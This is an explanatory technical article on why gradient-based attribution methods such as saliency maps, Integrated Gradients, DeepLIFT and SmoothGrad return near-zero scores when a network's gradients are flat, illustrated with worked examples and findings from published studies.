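# Why gradient-based attribution returns near-zero or uninformative scores when a model's gradients are flat

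## What gradient-based attribution computes

Gradient-based attribution methods explain individual predictions of a neural network. They give each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, an attribution score for how much it contributed to the network's output. They compute the scores from the gradient, which measures how the output responds to very small changes in each feature. For example, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) mention a network that predicts a medical condition from an image, where the scores could show a doctor which part of the image led to the recommendation.

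Where the model's output hardly responds to small changes in the input, the gradient is close to zero, so all these methods can give a score close to zero even to a feature that decides the prediction.

Gradient-based attribution grew out of a habit from linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of the features. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* describes the habit of multiplying each feature's value by its coefficient and looking at the largest products. Together with the model's constant term, the products add up to the prediction. A deep network has many layers of coefficients with nonlinear steps between them, so no single coefficient belongs to a pixel, and the gradient serves as a local substitute.

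### Classifiers, logits and gradients

A classifier takes an input x = (x1, x2, …, xd), a list of numbers with one per feature, and gives a score to each of several classes. The last layer of a network classifier usually produces one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all of them. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

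With two classes, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function. The probability of a class is p = sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is that class's logit minus the other's. This difference is also the class's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

An explanation needs a single output number, written F(x) here, but papers differ on which one they use. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the logit of the predicted class. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) uses that class's softmax probability. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses one symbol for either.

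The partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which F changes when feature i changes by a tiny amount and all other features stay fixed. If it equals 3, raising xᵢ by 0.001 raises F by about 0.003. The gradient is the list of these rates for all features. Standard software computes it with one forward and one backward pass through the network, however many features there are.

Ablation measures a feature's effect more directly than a gradient does, by removing or replacing the feature, running the model again and measuring how much the output changes. It needs a separate run for every feature, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels needs 50,176 runs if each pixel is a feature. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that such methods can take hours for a single image.

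Ablation also needs a value to represent an absent feature. These values come from a reference input called the baseline, written x′. Common baselines are all zeros (a black image), the average of the data, or a blurred copy of the input. A perturbed input is one that a user has altered by masking features, blending it with a baseline, or adding noise.

A flat region is a set of inputs on which the gradient of the chosen output is zero or nearly zero. An output, or a unit inside the network, is saturated when it has reached its limit and hardly responds to further change in its input. An input that saturates the chosen output is therefore in a flat region.

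### Four formulas

The plain gradient is the oldest and simplest of the four scores:

score of feature i = ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

The gradient of a model's output with respect to an input feature measures how fast the output would change if that feature moved slightly. Simonyan and colleagues took the gradient's absolute value and, for colour images, kept the largest value among each pixel's colour channels. They displayed the result as an image called a saliency map. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still presents a saliency map as the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel.

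Fong and Vedaldi point out an oddity. For a linear classifier the gradient is just the list of coefficients, so every image gets the same map, whatever it shows. Multiplying by the feature's value removes this defect and gives gradient times input:

score of feature i = xᵢ · ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

Gradient × input computes how much a feature's current value would contribute if the model were linear, with the slope it has at x. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, observe that this product implicitly uses a baseline of all zeros, since it treats xᵢ as a distance from zero.

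Ancona and colleagues use a linear model of savings to show how an input's gradient can differ from its contribution to the output. Capital after ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second one. The gradients are therefore 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar earns more in the second investment. But if the investor put $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, they contribute $105,000 and $10,000 to the final sum, and the first ranks higher. Ancona and colleagues call the gradients local scores and the contributions global scores. Much confusion about "importance" comes from interpreting local scores as global ones, or the reverse.

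Integrated Gradients (IG), which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, replaces the single gradient at x with an average over a path, the sequence of inputs between the baseline and the input:

score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and all features move together in a straight line. IG assigns each feature a share of the change in output between baseline and input. These shares add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, implementations approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line.

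IG attributes the change in a model's output between a baseline and the input, so different baselines can give different scores that are each correct. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take the function x1 · x2 at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), IG gives each feature a score of one half. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of 1. The score for x1 is 0 because x1 has the same value in the baseline and the input, which makes its factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ zero.

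Mask optimisation works differently on the surface. A mask m holds one number between 0 and 1 for each feature: 1 keeps the feature, 0 replaces it with its baseline value, and anything between blends the two. This produces a masked input,

x̃(m) = m · x + (1 − m) · x′, feature by feature.

In one version by Fong and Vedaldi, the "preservation game", a computer searches for the mask that minimises

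λ · Σ mᵢ − F(x̃(m)), and the score of feature i is the learned mᵢ.

The constant λ sets the penalty for keeping features, and the goal is to find a small part of the input that is enough to keep the output high. In the "deletion game", the goal is instead to find the smallest deletion that makes the output collapse, and the score for feature i is 1 − mᵢ. Both versions use gradient descent, which changes the mask in many small steps.

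### The same gradient at different inputs

All four methods depend on the same quantity. For the plain gradient, gradient times input and IG, the formulas make this obvious. For the mask it takes one application of the chain rule. Raising mᵢ slightly moves feature i of the masked input by xᵢ − x′ᵢ times that amount, so the output responds at the rate

∂F(x̃(m))/∂mᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ, with the last factor taken at x̃(m).

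Fong and Vedaldi show that, in the special case where the mask keeps everything and deletion means multiplying by zero, the gradient of the output with respect to the mask is exactly gradient times input. IG averages this product, taking the gradient at points along a straight path. Each point corresponds to a mask with the same value α for every feature.

| Method | Inputs at which it takes the gradient | What happens to the gradient |
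|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The input x | It is the score |
| Gradient times input | The input x | Multiplied by xᵢ |
| Integrated Gradients | Points on the line from x′ to x | Averaged, then multiplied by xᵢ − x′ᵢ |
| Optimised mask | The masked inputs along the search | Steers each change to the mask |

The methods therefore differ in where they sample the gradient and what they do with the samples. If F is flat at every sampled input, multiplying or averaging the gradients cannot recover the missing information, though sampling at other inputs may.

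### A classifier with two features

A very small classifier makes these effects easy to calculate:

F(x1, x2) = sigmoid(20(x1 + x2 − 1))

F is the probability of the class of interest, and the expression inside the sigmoid is its log-odds. The prediction to explain is at the input (1, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0). The factor 20 makes the change from low to high probability steep, and the −1 puts the midpoint of that change where the two features add up to 1.

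| Input | Log-odds | Probability F |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), both features present | 20 | 0.999999998 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1), one feature set to 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0), both features set to 0 | −20 | 0.000000002 |

Setting both features to 0 takes the probability from almost 1 to almost 0, and setting only one to 0 takes it to 0.5. Both features matter equally, because swapping x1 and x2 leaves the formula unchanged. Sundararajan and colleagues use a similar sigmoid of a sum, with the same input and baseline values, to argue that two features with identical roles should receive identical scores. An explanation of why this classifier's probability is high should therefore give x1 and x2 the same score, well away from zero.

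Shrikumar and colleagues built a simpler network for the same purpose. Its output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays constant. At (1, 1) its gradient is zero, and setting either input alone to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other input is enough to hold it at its limit. One could fairly argue that neither input matters on its own in this network, but not in the sigmoid classifier, where each single ablation halves the probability.

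### Three meanings of a near-zero score

At least three different situations can produce a printed score of 0.0000 for a feature whose value differs from its baseline.

A score may be zero because the feature has no influence. If the two-feature classifier received a third input x3 that its formula ignores, the derivative with respect to x3 would be zero at every input, and a zero score would be correct. Sundararajan and colleagues require that a variable's score always be zero when the function does not depend on that variable.

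A feature may influence the output and still score near zero because the gradient is flat at the inputs where the method samples it. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) notes that an output can depend crucially on an input while its gradient with respect to that input is near zero. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog gives the example of min(x, 5) with input 8 and baseline 0. The output is 5 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so x accounts for the entire difference. But the function is flat at 8, so its derivative there is zero. A score based on that derivative is a false negative, since removing x changes the output.

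Contributions may also cancel. The function 4x(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as x goes to 1. Its slope is 4 at the start and −4 at the end. Integrated gradients (IG) from 0 to 1 averages the slopes to exactly zero, although the slope is nonzero everywhere except at x = 0.5. The zero score correctly matches the difference in output between the two ends, but it doesn't show the rise and fall between them.

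Scores can cancel across the numbers that represent a single word or pixel, as well as along a path. A text model represents each word by a long list of numbers, and adding up their signed scores can give a total near zero when large positive and negative scores cancel. The same can happen across the colour channels of a pixel. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) avoid this by adding absolute values across the channels, but this loses the sign, which is informative. Ancona and colleagues found, for example, that covering pixels with negative scores in a handwritten digit could raise the output for the correct class.

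A flat gradient is easy to confuse with cancellation. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog reports that Inception, a 22-layer image classifier, gave a photograph of a fireboat a probability of 0.999961 for the correct class, yet gradient times input summed to only 0.000046 over the whole image. Large scores of opposite sign could produce such a total. However, when the image was brightened step by step from black, the prediction stopped rising at about a fifth of full brightness, which suggests a flat gradient.

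The right response to a near-zero score depends on its cause. If the feature has no influence, a developer can drop it. If the gradient is flat, the remedy is to sample it somewhere else or use ablation, since more samples inside the same flat region will not help. If positive and negative parts cancel, the gradient is informative, and the remedy is to look at those parts before adding them up. All three cases can produce a score of 0.0000, so developers need to tell them apart to use these scores.

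## When the gradient is zero at the input itself

A function is flat at a point when all its partial derivatives there are zero or nearly zero. Flatness at the input x alone is enough to make plain gradient and gradient times input scores zero or nearly zero, even for a feature that would change the output if it were reset to its baseline value.

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), is a nonlinear function common in neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. f rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the ReLU's input is −1, so its output is 0 and remains 0 if x changes slightly. The derivative of f is therefore exactly 0, yet setting x back to 0 lowers f from 1 to 0. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Baseline Computation for Attribution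 Methods Based on Interpolated Inputs*, use the same function and recover this change by integrating the derivative from 0 to 2, which gives 1.

Other functions flatten gradually. The function f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x) has the slope 5 · exp(−5x):

| x | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.632 | 1.839 |
| 0.5 | 0.918 | 0.410 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 0.99995 | 0.0002 |

At x = 1 the output has risen by 0.993, but gradient times input gives x a score of only 0.034. The two-feature classifier is a more extreme case. At (1, 1) its gradient is 20 · F · (1 − F), or about 0.00000004 for each feature. In 32-bit arithmetic F rounds to exactly 1, so the formula gives exactly 0.

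Rescaling a tiny but nonzero gradient solves the problem in the two-feature classifier, because both features have the same gradient. But in a large network, the remaining gradient can point to the wrong features. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph that Inception classified as a reflex camera with probability 0.9938. Most pixels with high gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it, and blacking out those areas raised the probability slightly, to 0.9966.

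### The Sensitivity axiom

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed an axiom, Sensitivity, that rules out this failure. If an input and a baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, a method must give that feature a non-zero score. The plain gradient violates the axiom for 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with input 2 and baseline 0. IG satisfies it because, by completeness, the only feature that differs receives the whole change in output.

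The axiom sets no minimum score, so 0.034 for 1 − exp(−5x) satisfies it. It also applies only when the input and baseline differ in a single feature. In Shrikumar and colleagues' network, a sum capped at 1, the input (1, 1) differs from the baseline (0, 0) in both features, so a method could score both at zero without violating the axiom. Completeness is stricter in both cases because it fixes the sum of the scores.

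### Which parts of a network flatten the gradient

Either a softmax at the output or the hidden layers alone can flatten a gradient. The backward pass multiplies the slopes of the units along each route from an input to the output, then adds the products. A single zero slope makes a route's product zero, so if every route contains one, the input's gradient is zero.

A ReLU is inactive when its input is negative, and its slope is then zero. The capped sum has a single ReLU, h = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), and outputs 1 − h. At the baseline, h is 1. At (1, 1), the ReLU's input is −1, so h is 0 and the output is 1. The prediction depends on this ReLU being inactive, but an inactive ReLU blocks the gradient. Two older methods, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, discard negative signals at each ReLU during the backward pass. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that this doesn't help here.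 The output falls as h rises, so the signal reaching the ReLU is negative and both methods discard it.

Sigmoid and tanh units flatten when their input is far from zero. A sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, and it falls to 0.0066 at an input of 5 and 0.000045 at an input of 10. The slope of tanh at an input of 5 is about 0.0002.

Whole layers can also stop responding. Sundararajan and colleagues brightened 30 photographs step by step from black and compared the activity inside Inception with its activity at full brightness. In one deep layer of 50,176 units, the activity pattern hardly changed after 60% brightness. They suggest that gradients flatten late in training, once the network has learned a feature well and the input lies far from the decision boundary. However, results from Shrikumar and colleagues suggested to them that saturation is uncommon in networks that classify handwritten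 digits. They scored each pixel and used the scores to choose which pixels to erase to turn one digit into another. IG did about as well as gradient times input.

A max operation passes on the largest of its inputs, so it has a slope of 1 for that input and 0 for the rest. Many image networks use it to summarise neighbouring values. A minimum does the same with the smallest input. At (1, 3), the function min(x1, x2) has a slope of 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, although setting either input to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. IG from (0, 0) also gives x2 a score of 0, because x1 is the smaller value all along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Sundararajan and colleagues regard x1 as the critical variable and call the choice between this answer and an equal split "somewhat subjective".

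Long recurrent chains shrink a gradient through repeated multiplication. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a hidden state forward. The gradient for an early step therefore contains one factor for each later step. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control what it stores, forgets and outputs. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, show that when the terms containing the weight matrices die out, each factor is approximately

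output gate · (1 − tanh²(c)) · forget gate,

where c is the stored value. None of these three numbers exceeds 1. With a factor of 0.9 per step, a gradient shrinks to 0.0006 of its size over 70 steps. The gates let an LSTM remember well enough to predict, but the gradient can still be too small to show what it remembered.

Ismail and colleagues tested this on artificial sequences of random noise, each with 100 steps and 100 features. They raised a block of features in one class and lowered it in the other. When the block covered steps 30 to 70, an LSTM classified 98.6% of sequences correctly, so it must have used those steps. But its gradient map scored 0.000 for overlap with the signal, on a scale from 0 to 1. High scores are hard to reach on this scale, since even their best network for this task scored only 0.124. The map also scored 0.000 when the block covered the first 30 steps, but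 there the LSTM was right only 53.4% of the time. It had hardly learned the task, so that score is not evidence of a false negative.

Their brain-scan experiment shows that the gradient can also highlight the wrong steps. An LSTM had to recognise which task a person was doing from a scan that covered the task and then a rest period. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance. Yet more than 70% of the LSTM's top-scoring tenth of features came from the rest period, and removing that tenth lowered its accuracy by only 2%. When they removed the features that a modified network had picked out, the original LSTM's accuracy fell by 6%.

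The modified network uses input-cell attention, which lets every step draw directly on all earlier inputs and so gives the gradient a shorter route. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) describes a training procedure that removed the bias towards late steps in a similar test. Both methods produce a new network, so they can't explain a prediction by an LSTM that is already in use, but IG can. Sundararajan and colleagues examined why an LSTM language model gave the word "than" a probability of 0.53 after "the shareholders claimed more". IG gave "more" a score of 0.66, while the plain gradient gave it −0.0009.

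Rounding and hard thresholds are the most extreme causes of zero gradients. A function that returns 1 when x1 + x2 exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise, has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, where the slope is undefined, so sampling the gradient at other inputs does not help. IG also loses completeness, which holds only for continuous functions.

### Networks with a known explanation

It is hard to tell whether an attribution method is right about a trained network, because nobody knows exactly how the network reached its answer. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided this problem by setting the weights of four LSTMs by hand. They solve three tasks perfectly:

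- Counting: decide whether a string of a's and b's contains more a's than b's. The network adds to a counter for each a and subtracts for each b.
- Subsequences: decide whether a string contains ab, bc, cd or dc, with other letters allowed in between. One network uses seven counters. Another imitates a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads.
- Brackets: predict which closing bracket must come next. The network keeps a stack of the brackets that are still open.

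Hao compared the plain gradient, gradient times input, IG with an all-zero baseline, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and occlusion, which ablates a letter by setting it to zero. Hao used all five to explain logits, so any flatness came from the hidden units and not from a softmax.

To test saturation, Hao varied a constant u in the subsequence network with counters. Each counter moves in steps of tanh(u), so a larger u pushes the units further into saturation without changing the network's decisions. In the test string, accb, the a and the b decide the answer. At u = 8, gradient times input gave a heatmap of zeros, as the chain of slopes predicts, because the slope of tanh at 8 is only about 0.0000005. IG still gave non-zero scores at u = 64, but its heatmaps for u = 8, 16 and 64 differed, even though the step sizes of the three networks differ by less than 0.001.

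Even IG gave only zeros in the bracket network. The network multiplies a number by a large constant before applying tanh, which makes the unit almost a hard threshold. LRP did highlight the matching bracket, but occlusion found it only some of the time.

LRP has a different weakness. It starts with the output and works backwards, dividing each unit's score among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. In the counting network the counter returns to zero after any opening stretch with equal numbers of a's and b's. A stored value of zero contributes nothing, so LRP gives that whole stretch a score of zero, although every letter in it counts. Hao varied how close the gates were to 1 and tested 1,000 random strings that contained such a stretch:

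| Gate value | Accuracy of the network | Strings where LRP left the balanced stretch blank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.982 | 90.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.993 | 96.1% | 2.2% |
| 0.998 | 99.8% | 6.5% |
| 0.999 | 100.0% | 22.0% |
| 0.999994 | 100.0% | 99.8% |

When the gates are slightly below 1, the counter leaks and never returns exactly to zero. The leak causes some wrong answers but keeps the LRP scores nonzero. LRP failed more often as the network counted more exactly. From the fourth row to the last, blank stretches rose from 22.0% to 99.8% with no change in accuracy, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the failure.

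Hao also measured how useful the scores were on 100 strings that each contained one of the four subsequences. Hao removed the highest-scoring letter from each string, recomputed the scores and repeated this until no such subsequence was left. A good method needs few removals. The table gives the average share of the string removed.

| Method | Network with counters | Network with automaton |
|---|---|---|
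| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| IG | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| LRP | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Plain gradient | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |

IG came close to the best possible result on one network and to random order on the other, although both networks classify every string identically. In the automaton, the plain gradient, gradient times input and LRP gave nonzero scores only to the last letter. Occlusion did best there, but it can also miss letters that matter. In the string aacb, removing either a leaves the other to form the subsequence ab, so occlusion gives both a's a score of zero in the network with counters.

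Some zeros in the study came from cancellation rather than saturation. In the counting network, the plain gradient is positive for one of the two numbers that encode a letter and equally negative for the other, so each letter's total is zero. The networks are also more saturated than they need to be, because Hao chose large constants to make their behaviour exact. The results show that these failures can happen in a network that works perfectly, but not how often they happen in trained networks.

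### Finite differences instead of slopes

DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, keeps the backward pass but replaces the slope of each nonlinear unit with a multiplier. It runs the network on a reference input, or baseline, and then on the actual input, recording every unit's activity each time. Under the Rescale rule, a unit's multiplier is the change in its output between the two runs divided by the change in its input. DeepLIFT chains these multipliers as the ordinary backward pass chains slopes. A feature's score is its change from the reference times its total multiplier, and the scores add up to the change in the network's output.

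In the capped sum, the input to the ReLU falls from 1 at the reference (0, 0) to −1 at (1, 1), and its output falls from 1 to 0. The multiplier is therefore −1/−2 = 0.5, whereas the ReLU's slope at (1, 1) is 0. Each feature scores 0.5. In the two-feature classifier, the log-odds rise by 40 and the probability rises by almost 1, so the multiplier is about 1/40. Each feature contributes 20 to the log-odds and so again scores about 0.5, which is seven orders of magnitude larger than its plain gradient score.

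LRP is closely related to DeepLIFT. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) describes both methods as gradients with a substitute slope. For a unit σ with input z, LRP uses σ(z)/z, and DeepLIFT uses (σ(z) − σ(z′))/(z − z′), where z′ is the unit's input in the reference run. For an inactive ReLU, σ(z)/z is zero, like the true slope. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), the first paper on DeepLIFT, notes that LRP therefore reduces to gradient times input in networks with piecewise linear units such as ReLUs. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) extends this to the Rescale rule when the reference is all zeros and the units return 0 for an input of 0. The match with gradient times input is exact for ReLU networks without constant terms, but not for tanh, where σ(5)/5 is about 0.2 and the slope is about 0.0002.

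The Rescale rule still fails on min(x1, x2), which a network can compute as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). At (1, 3), the ReLU's input is 1 − 3 = −2, so its output is 0, the same as at the reference (0, 0). Because the output hasn't changed, the multiplier is 0 and x1 gets the whole score of 1. A second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative changes to a unit's input separately. The change of +1 from x1 raises the ReLU's output by 1 if applied first and by 0 if applied after the change of −3 from x2, for an average of 0.5. The same calculation gives −0.5 for the change from x2. With these values in the formula, x1 and x2 each score 0.5.

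This matters when a prediction requires two features to be present together. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on artificial DNA sequences, and one of its tasks was to detect whether two short patterns were both present. Gradient times input, IG and the Rescale rule sometimes gave one of the patterns a score of zero or less. RevealCancel did not, at least for strong examples of the pattern. They left open how to handle max operations and recurrent networks.

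Finite differences also have a cost, which Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate with two networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

These networks give the same output for every input. At (3, 1) both return 1, and at the reference (0, 0) both return 0. In f, the outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 0.5. This gives scores of 1.5 for x1 and −0.5 for x2. In g, 1 is subtracted inside the first ReLU, whose multiplier is 2/3, and the outer ReLU's multiplier is 1. This gives scores of 2 for x1 and −1 for x2. IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks because it depends only on the function, not on how a network computes it. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property Implementation Invariance.

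They say the difference arises because the chain rule fails for finite differences. Along a single chain of units, the ratios multiply correctly because the intermediate changes cancel. Where several inputs meet, the rule can fail because moving a constant from one unit to another changes how credit is divided. Neither answer is plainly wrong, since both add up to 1, and the −1 for x2 in g matches ablation, where setting x2 to 0 raises the output from 1 to 2.

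The objection is still serious, because training could produce either network by chance, and a user would get different explanations for identical behaviour. But IG's advantage is smaller in practice than in theory. Two trained networks are rarely equal at every input, and Hao found that IG's heatmaps can differ between networks that are almost equal. Sarpong and Commey also note that the Rescale rule converges to IG when the input changes in small increments.

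### Averaging over small noise

Another repair samples the gradient at several nearby inputs. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, introduced, adds random noise to the input n times and averages the gradients:

score of feature i = (1/n) · Σ ∂F(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ

Each εₖ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. For images, Smilkov and colleagues recommend setting σ to 10% to 20% of the pixel value range, and they saw little improvement beyond 50 samples. They designed the method for gradients that fluctuate sharply between almost identical images. They describe saturation as a separate problem, which IG, DeepLIFT and LRP address.

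For 1 − exp(−5x) at x = 1, noise with σ = 0.2 raises the average slope from 0.034 to 0.056, still far below the function's change of 0.993 from the baseline. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, a noisy sample has a non-zero slope only if it falls below 1. With σ = 0.4, or 20% of the distance from the baseline, about one sample in 160 does, so the average of 50 samples is exactly zero about 73% of the time. In the two-feature classifier, σ = 0.2 raises each score from 0.00000004 to less than 0.01, while DeepLIFT gives 0.5.

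Averaging gradients over noisy samples therefore recovers a signal only if the samples often reach the edge of the flat region. More noise makes this more likely, but it also makes the samples look less like the input the user wants to explain.

Escaping the flat region by adding noise is even harder with images, because independent noise on many pixels averages out. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and noise of 20% on each of them typically changes the average brightness by only 0.05% of the full range. Inception's output typically flattened at about a fifth of full brightness, so noise almost never dims a photograph enough to leave the flat region. Noise might leave it in another way, such as by destroying an object's texture, but this isn't guaranteed. Sundararajan and colleagues make the same point about methods that fit a simple model to outputs near the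 input.

Researchers disagree about whether SmoothGrad smooths the gradient. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, show that for smooth functions it approximately equals the plain gradient plus terms made of higher derivatives and powers of σ. They conclude that it does not smooth the gradient. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) treats it as smoothing and adds that users still choose the noise level by rule of thumb. Under either interpretation, SmoothGrad returns zero in a wide flat region, because the higher derivatives are zero there too. VarGrad, a variant that uses the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean, also returns zero there.

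## How the choice of output flattens the gradient

A classifier's last step can flatten its gradient. The softmax or sigmoid that turns logits into probabilities levels off near 0 and 1, so the gradient of the probability can be close to zero even when the gradient of the logit at the same input is large.

### Four outputs of one classifier

Suppose a classifier has two classes and softmax receives the logits z and 0. The probability of the class of interest is p = sigmoid(z), and z is also its log-odds. By the chain rule, the gradient of any output that depends on z is the gradient of z multiplied by the slope of that output with respect to z. For the probability, the slope is

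dp/dz = e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z))² = p(1 − p).

The derivative of log p with respect to z is 1/p times p(1 − p), which equals 1 − p. The derivative of log(1 − p) is −p. The log-odds are log p − log(1 − p), so their derivative is (1 − p) + p = 1, the same as that of z.

| Output | Factor on the logit gradient | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | p(1 − p) | 0.0001 | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
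| Log-probability | 1 − p | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| Logit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log-odds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The probability p is flat near 0 and near 1. Taking its logarithm restores the gradient when p is near 0, but not when p is near 1. This matters because users mostly want explanations of the predicted class, and a confident model gives that class a probability near 1. The cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers minimise in training, is minus the log-probability of the correct class, so it is also flat when that probability is near 1. *GAUGE* (2026), which describes a method for classifying data when some of its sources are missing, gives this as the reason for differentiating the predicted class's logit instead of the loss.

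In the two-feature classifier, the log-odds are 20(x1 + x2 − 1), which have a slope of 20 for each feature at every input. The other outputs have these gradients per feature:

| Input | Probability | Log-probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.00000004 | 0.00000004 | 20 |
| (1, 0) | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| (0, 0) | 0.00000004 | 20 | 20 |

At (1, 1), gradient times input on the log-odds gives each feature a score of 20. The two scores add up to 40, the increase in log-odds from the baseline to the input.

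The gradient of the probability is tiny but correct. Lowering x1 from 1 to 0.99 lowers the log-odds by 0.2 but the probability by only about 0.0000000005. Someone who reads this gradient as x1's contribution to the prediction will wrongly conclude that x1 contributes almost nothing.

Ablation results also depend on the choice of output. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of the language model Llama-2, points out that a rise in probability from 99% to 99.9999% changes the log-probability by only 0.01. The same rise takes the log-odds from 4.6 to 13.8. A component responsible for it would look negligible if the output were log-probability, but important if it were log-odds.

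Changing the output removes only the flatness that the last step adds. If the hidden layers have already made the logit's gradient zero, as in some of Hao's handmade networks, multiplying it by any factor in the table still gives zero.

### Rounding to an exact zero

The gradient of the probability at (1, 1) is about 0.00000004, but 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gives exactly 0. 32-bit numbers have 24 significant bits, so the next number above 1 is 1 + 2^(−23). Adding less than half of that gap, or about 0.00000006, leaves 1 unchanged. The sigmoid's denominator here is 1 + e^(−20), and e^(−20) is about 0.000000002, so the sum rounds to 1. This makes p exactly 1 and p(1 − p) exactly 0.

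Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, derives the general rule. With b significant bits, the sum rounds to 1 once the log-odds exceed b · ln 2:

| Number format | Significant bits | Log-odds above which p rounds to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16-bit) | 8 | 5.545 |
| 32-bit | 24 | 16.636 |
| 64-bit | 53 | 36.737 |

The two-feature classifier's log-odds of 20 exceed the limit in 32-bit arithmetic but not in 64-bit. In bfloat16, which is common in language models, a probability of about 0.996 is enough to reach the limit.

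*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) reports this rounding in the standard softmax and cross-entropy functions of the main software libraries. With logits of 9, −9 and −9, the tested functions returned a log-probability of zero and a zero gradient for the first logit. The true gradient's magnitude is about 0.00000003.

When several logits depend on the input, rounding can produce a wrong gradient instead of a zero one. It removes only the term for the largest logit. The software computes the other terms from small probabilities without adding 1 to them, so they survive. The result then depends on how the network divides the log-odds between its logits. Writing s for x1 + x2 − 1, three versions of the two-feature classifier give the same probabilities but different 32-bit gradients at (1, 1):

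| Logits of the two classes | Computed gradient per feature |
|---|---|
| 20s and 0 | 0 |
| 10s and −10s | 0.00000002 |
| 0 and −20s | 0.00000004 (correct) |

Probabilities this close to 1 are common in language models. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in its training experiments, the problem affected 30% to 40% of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Many of these tokens were part of chat formatting or programming syntax, which are easy to predict. The gradients in those experiments were used for training, but attribution uses the same backward pass.

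Barron and colleagues fix the functions by rearranging the formula so that the software never adds e^(−20) to 1 before computing the gradient. Maaz found extreme inputs for which a version of this fix returned undefined gradients, and published a variant that handles them. Even an accurate function returns the true gradient, which is only 0.00000004 in this case. That is enough to compare x1 with x2, but anyone who reads the number as a contribution will still take it for zero.

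### Adding the same function to every logit

Using the logit avoids both the flat curve and the rounding, but logits can change without changing the probabilities. Adding the same number t to every logit multiplies every exponential by e^t, which cancels when softmax divides by their sum.

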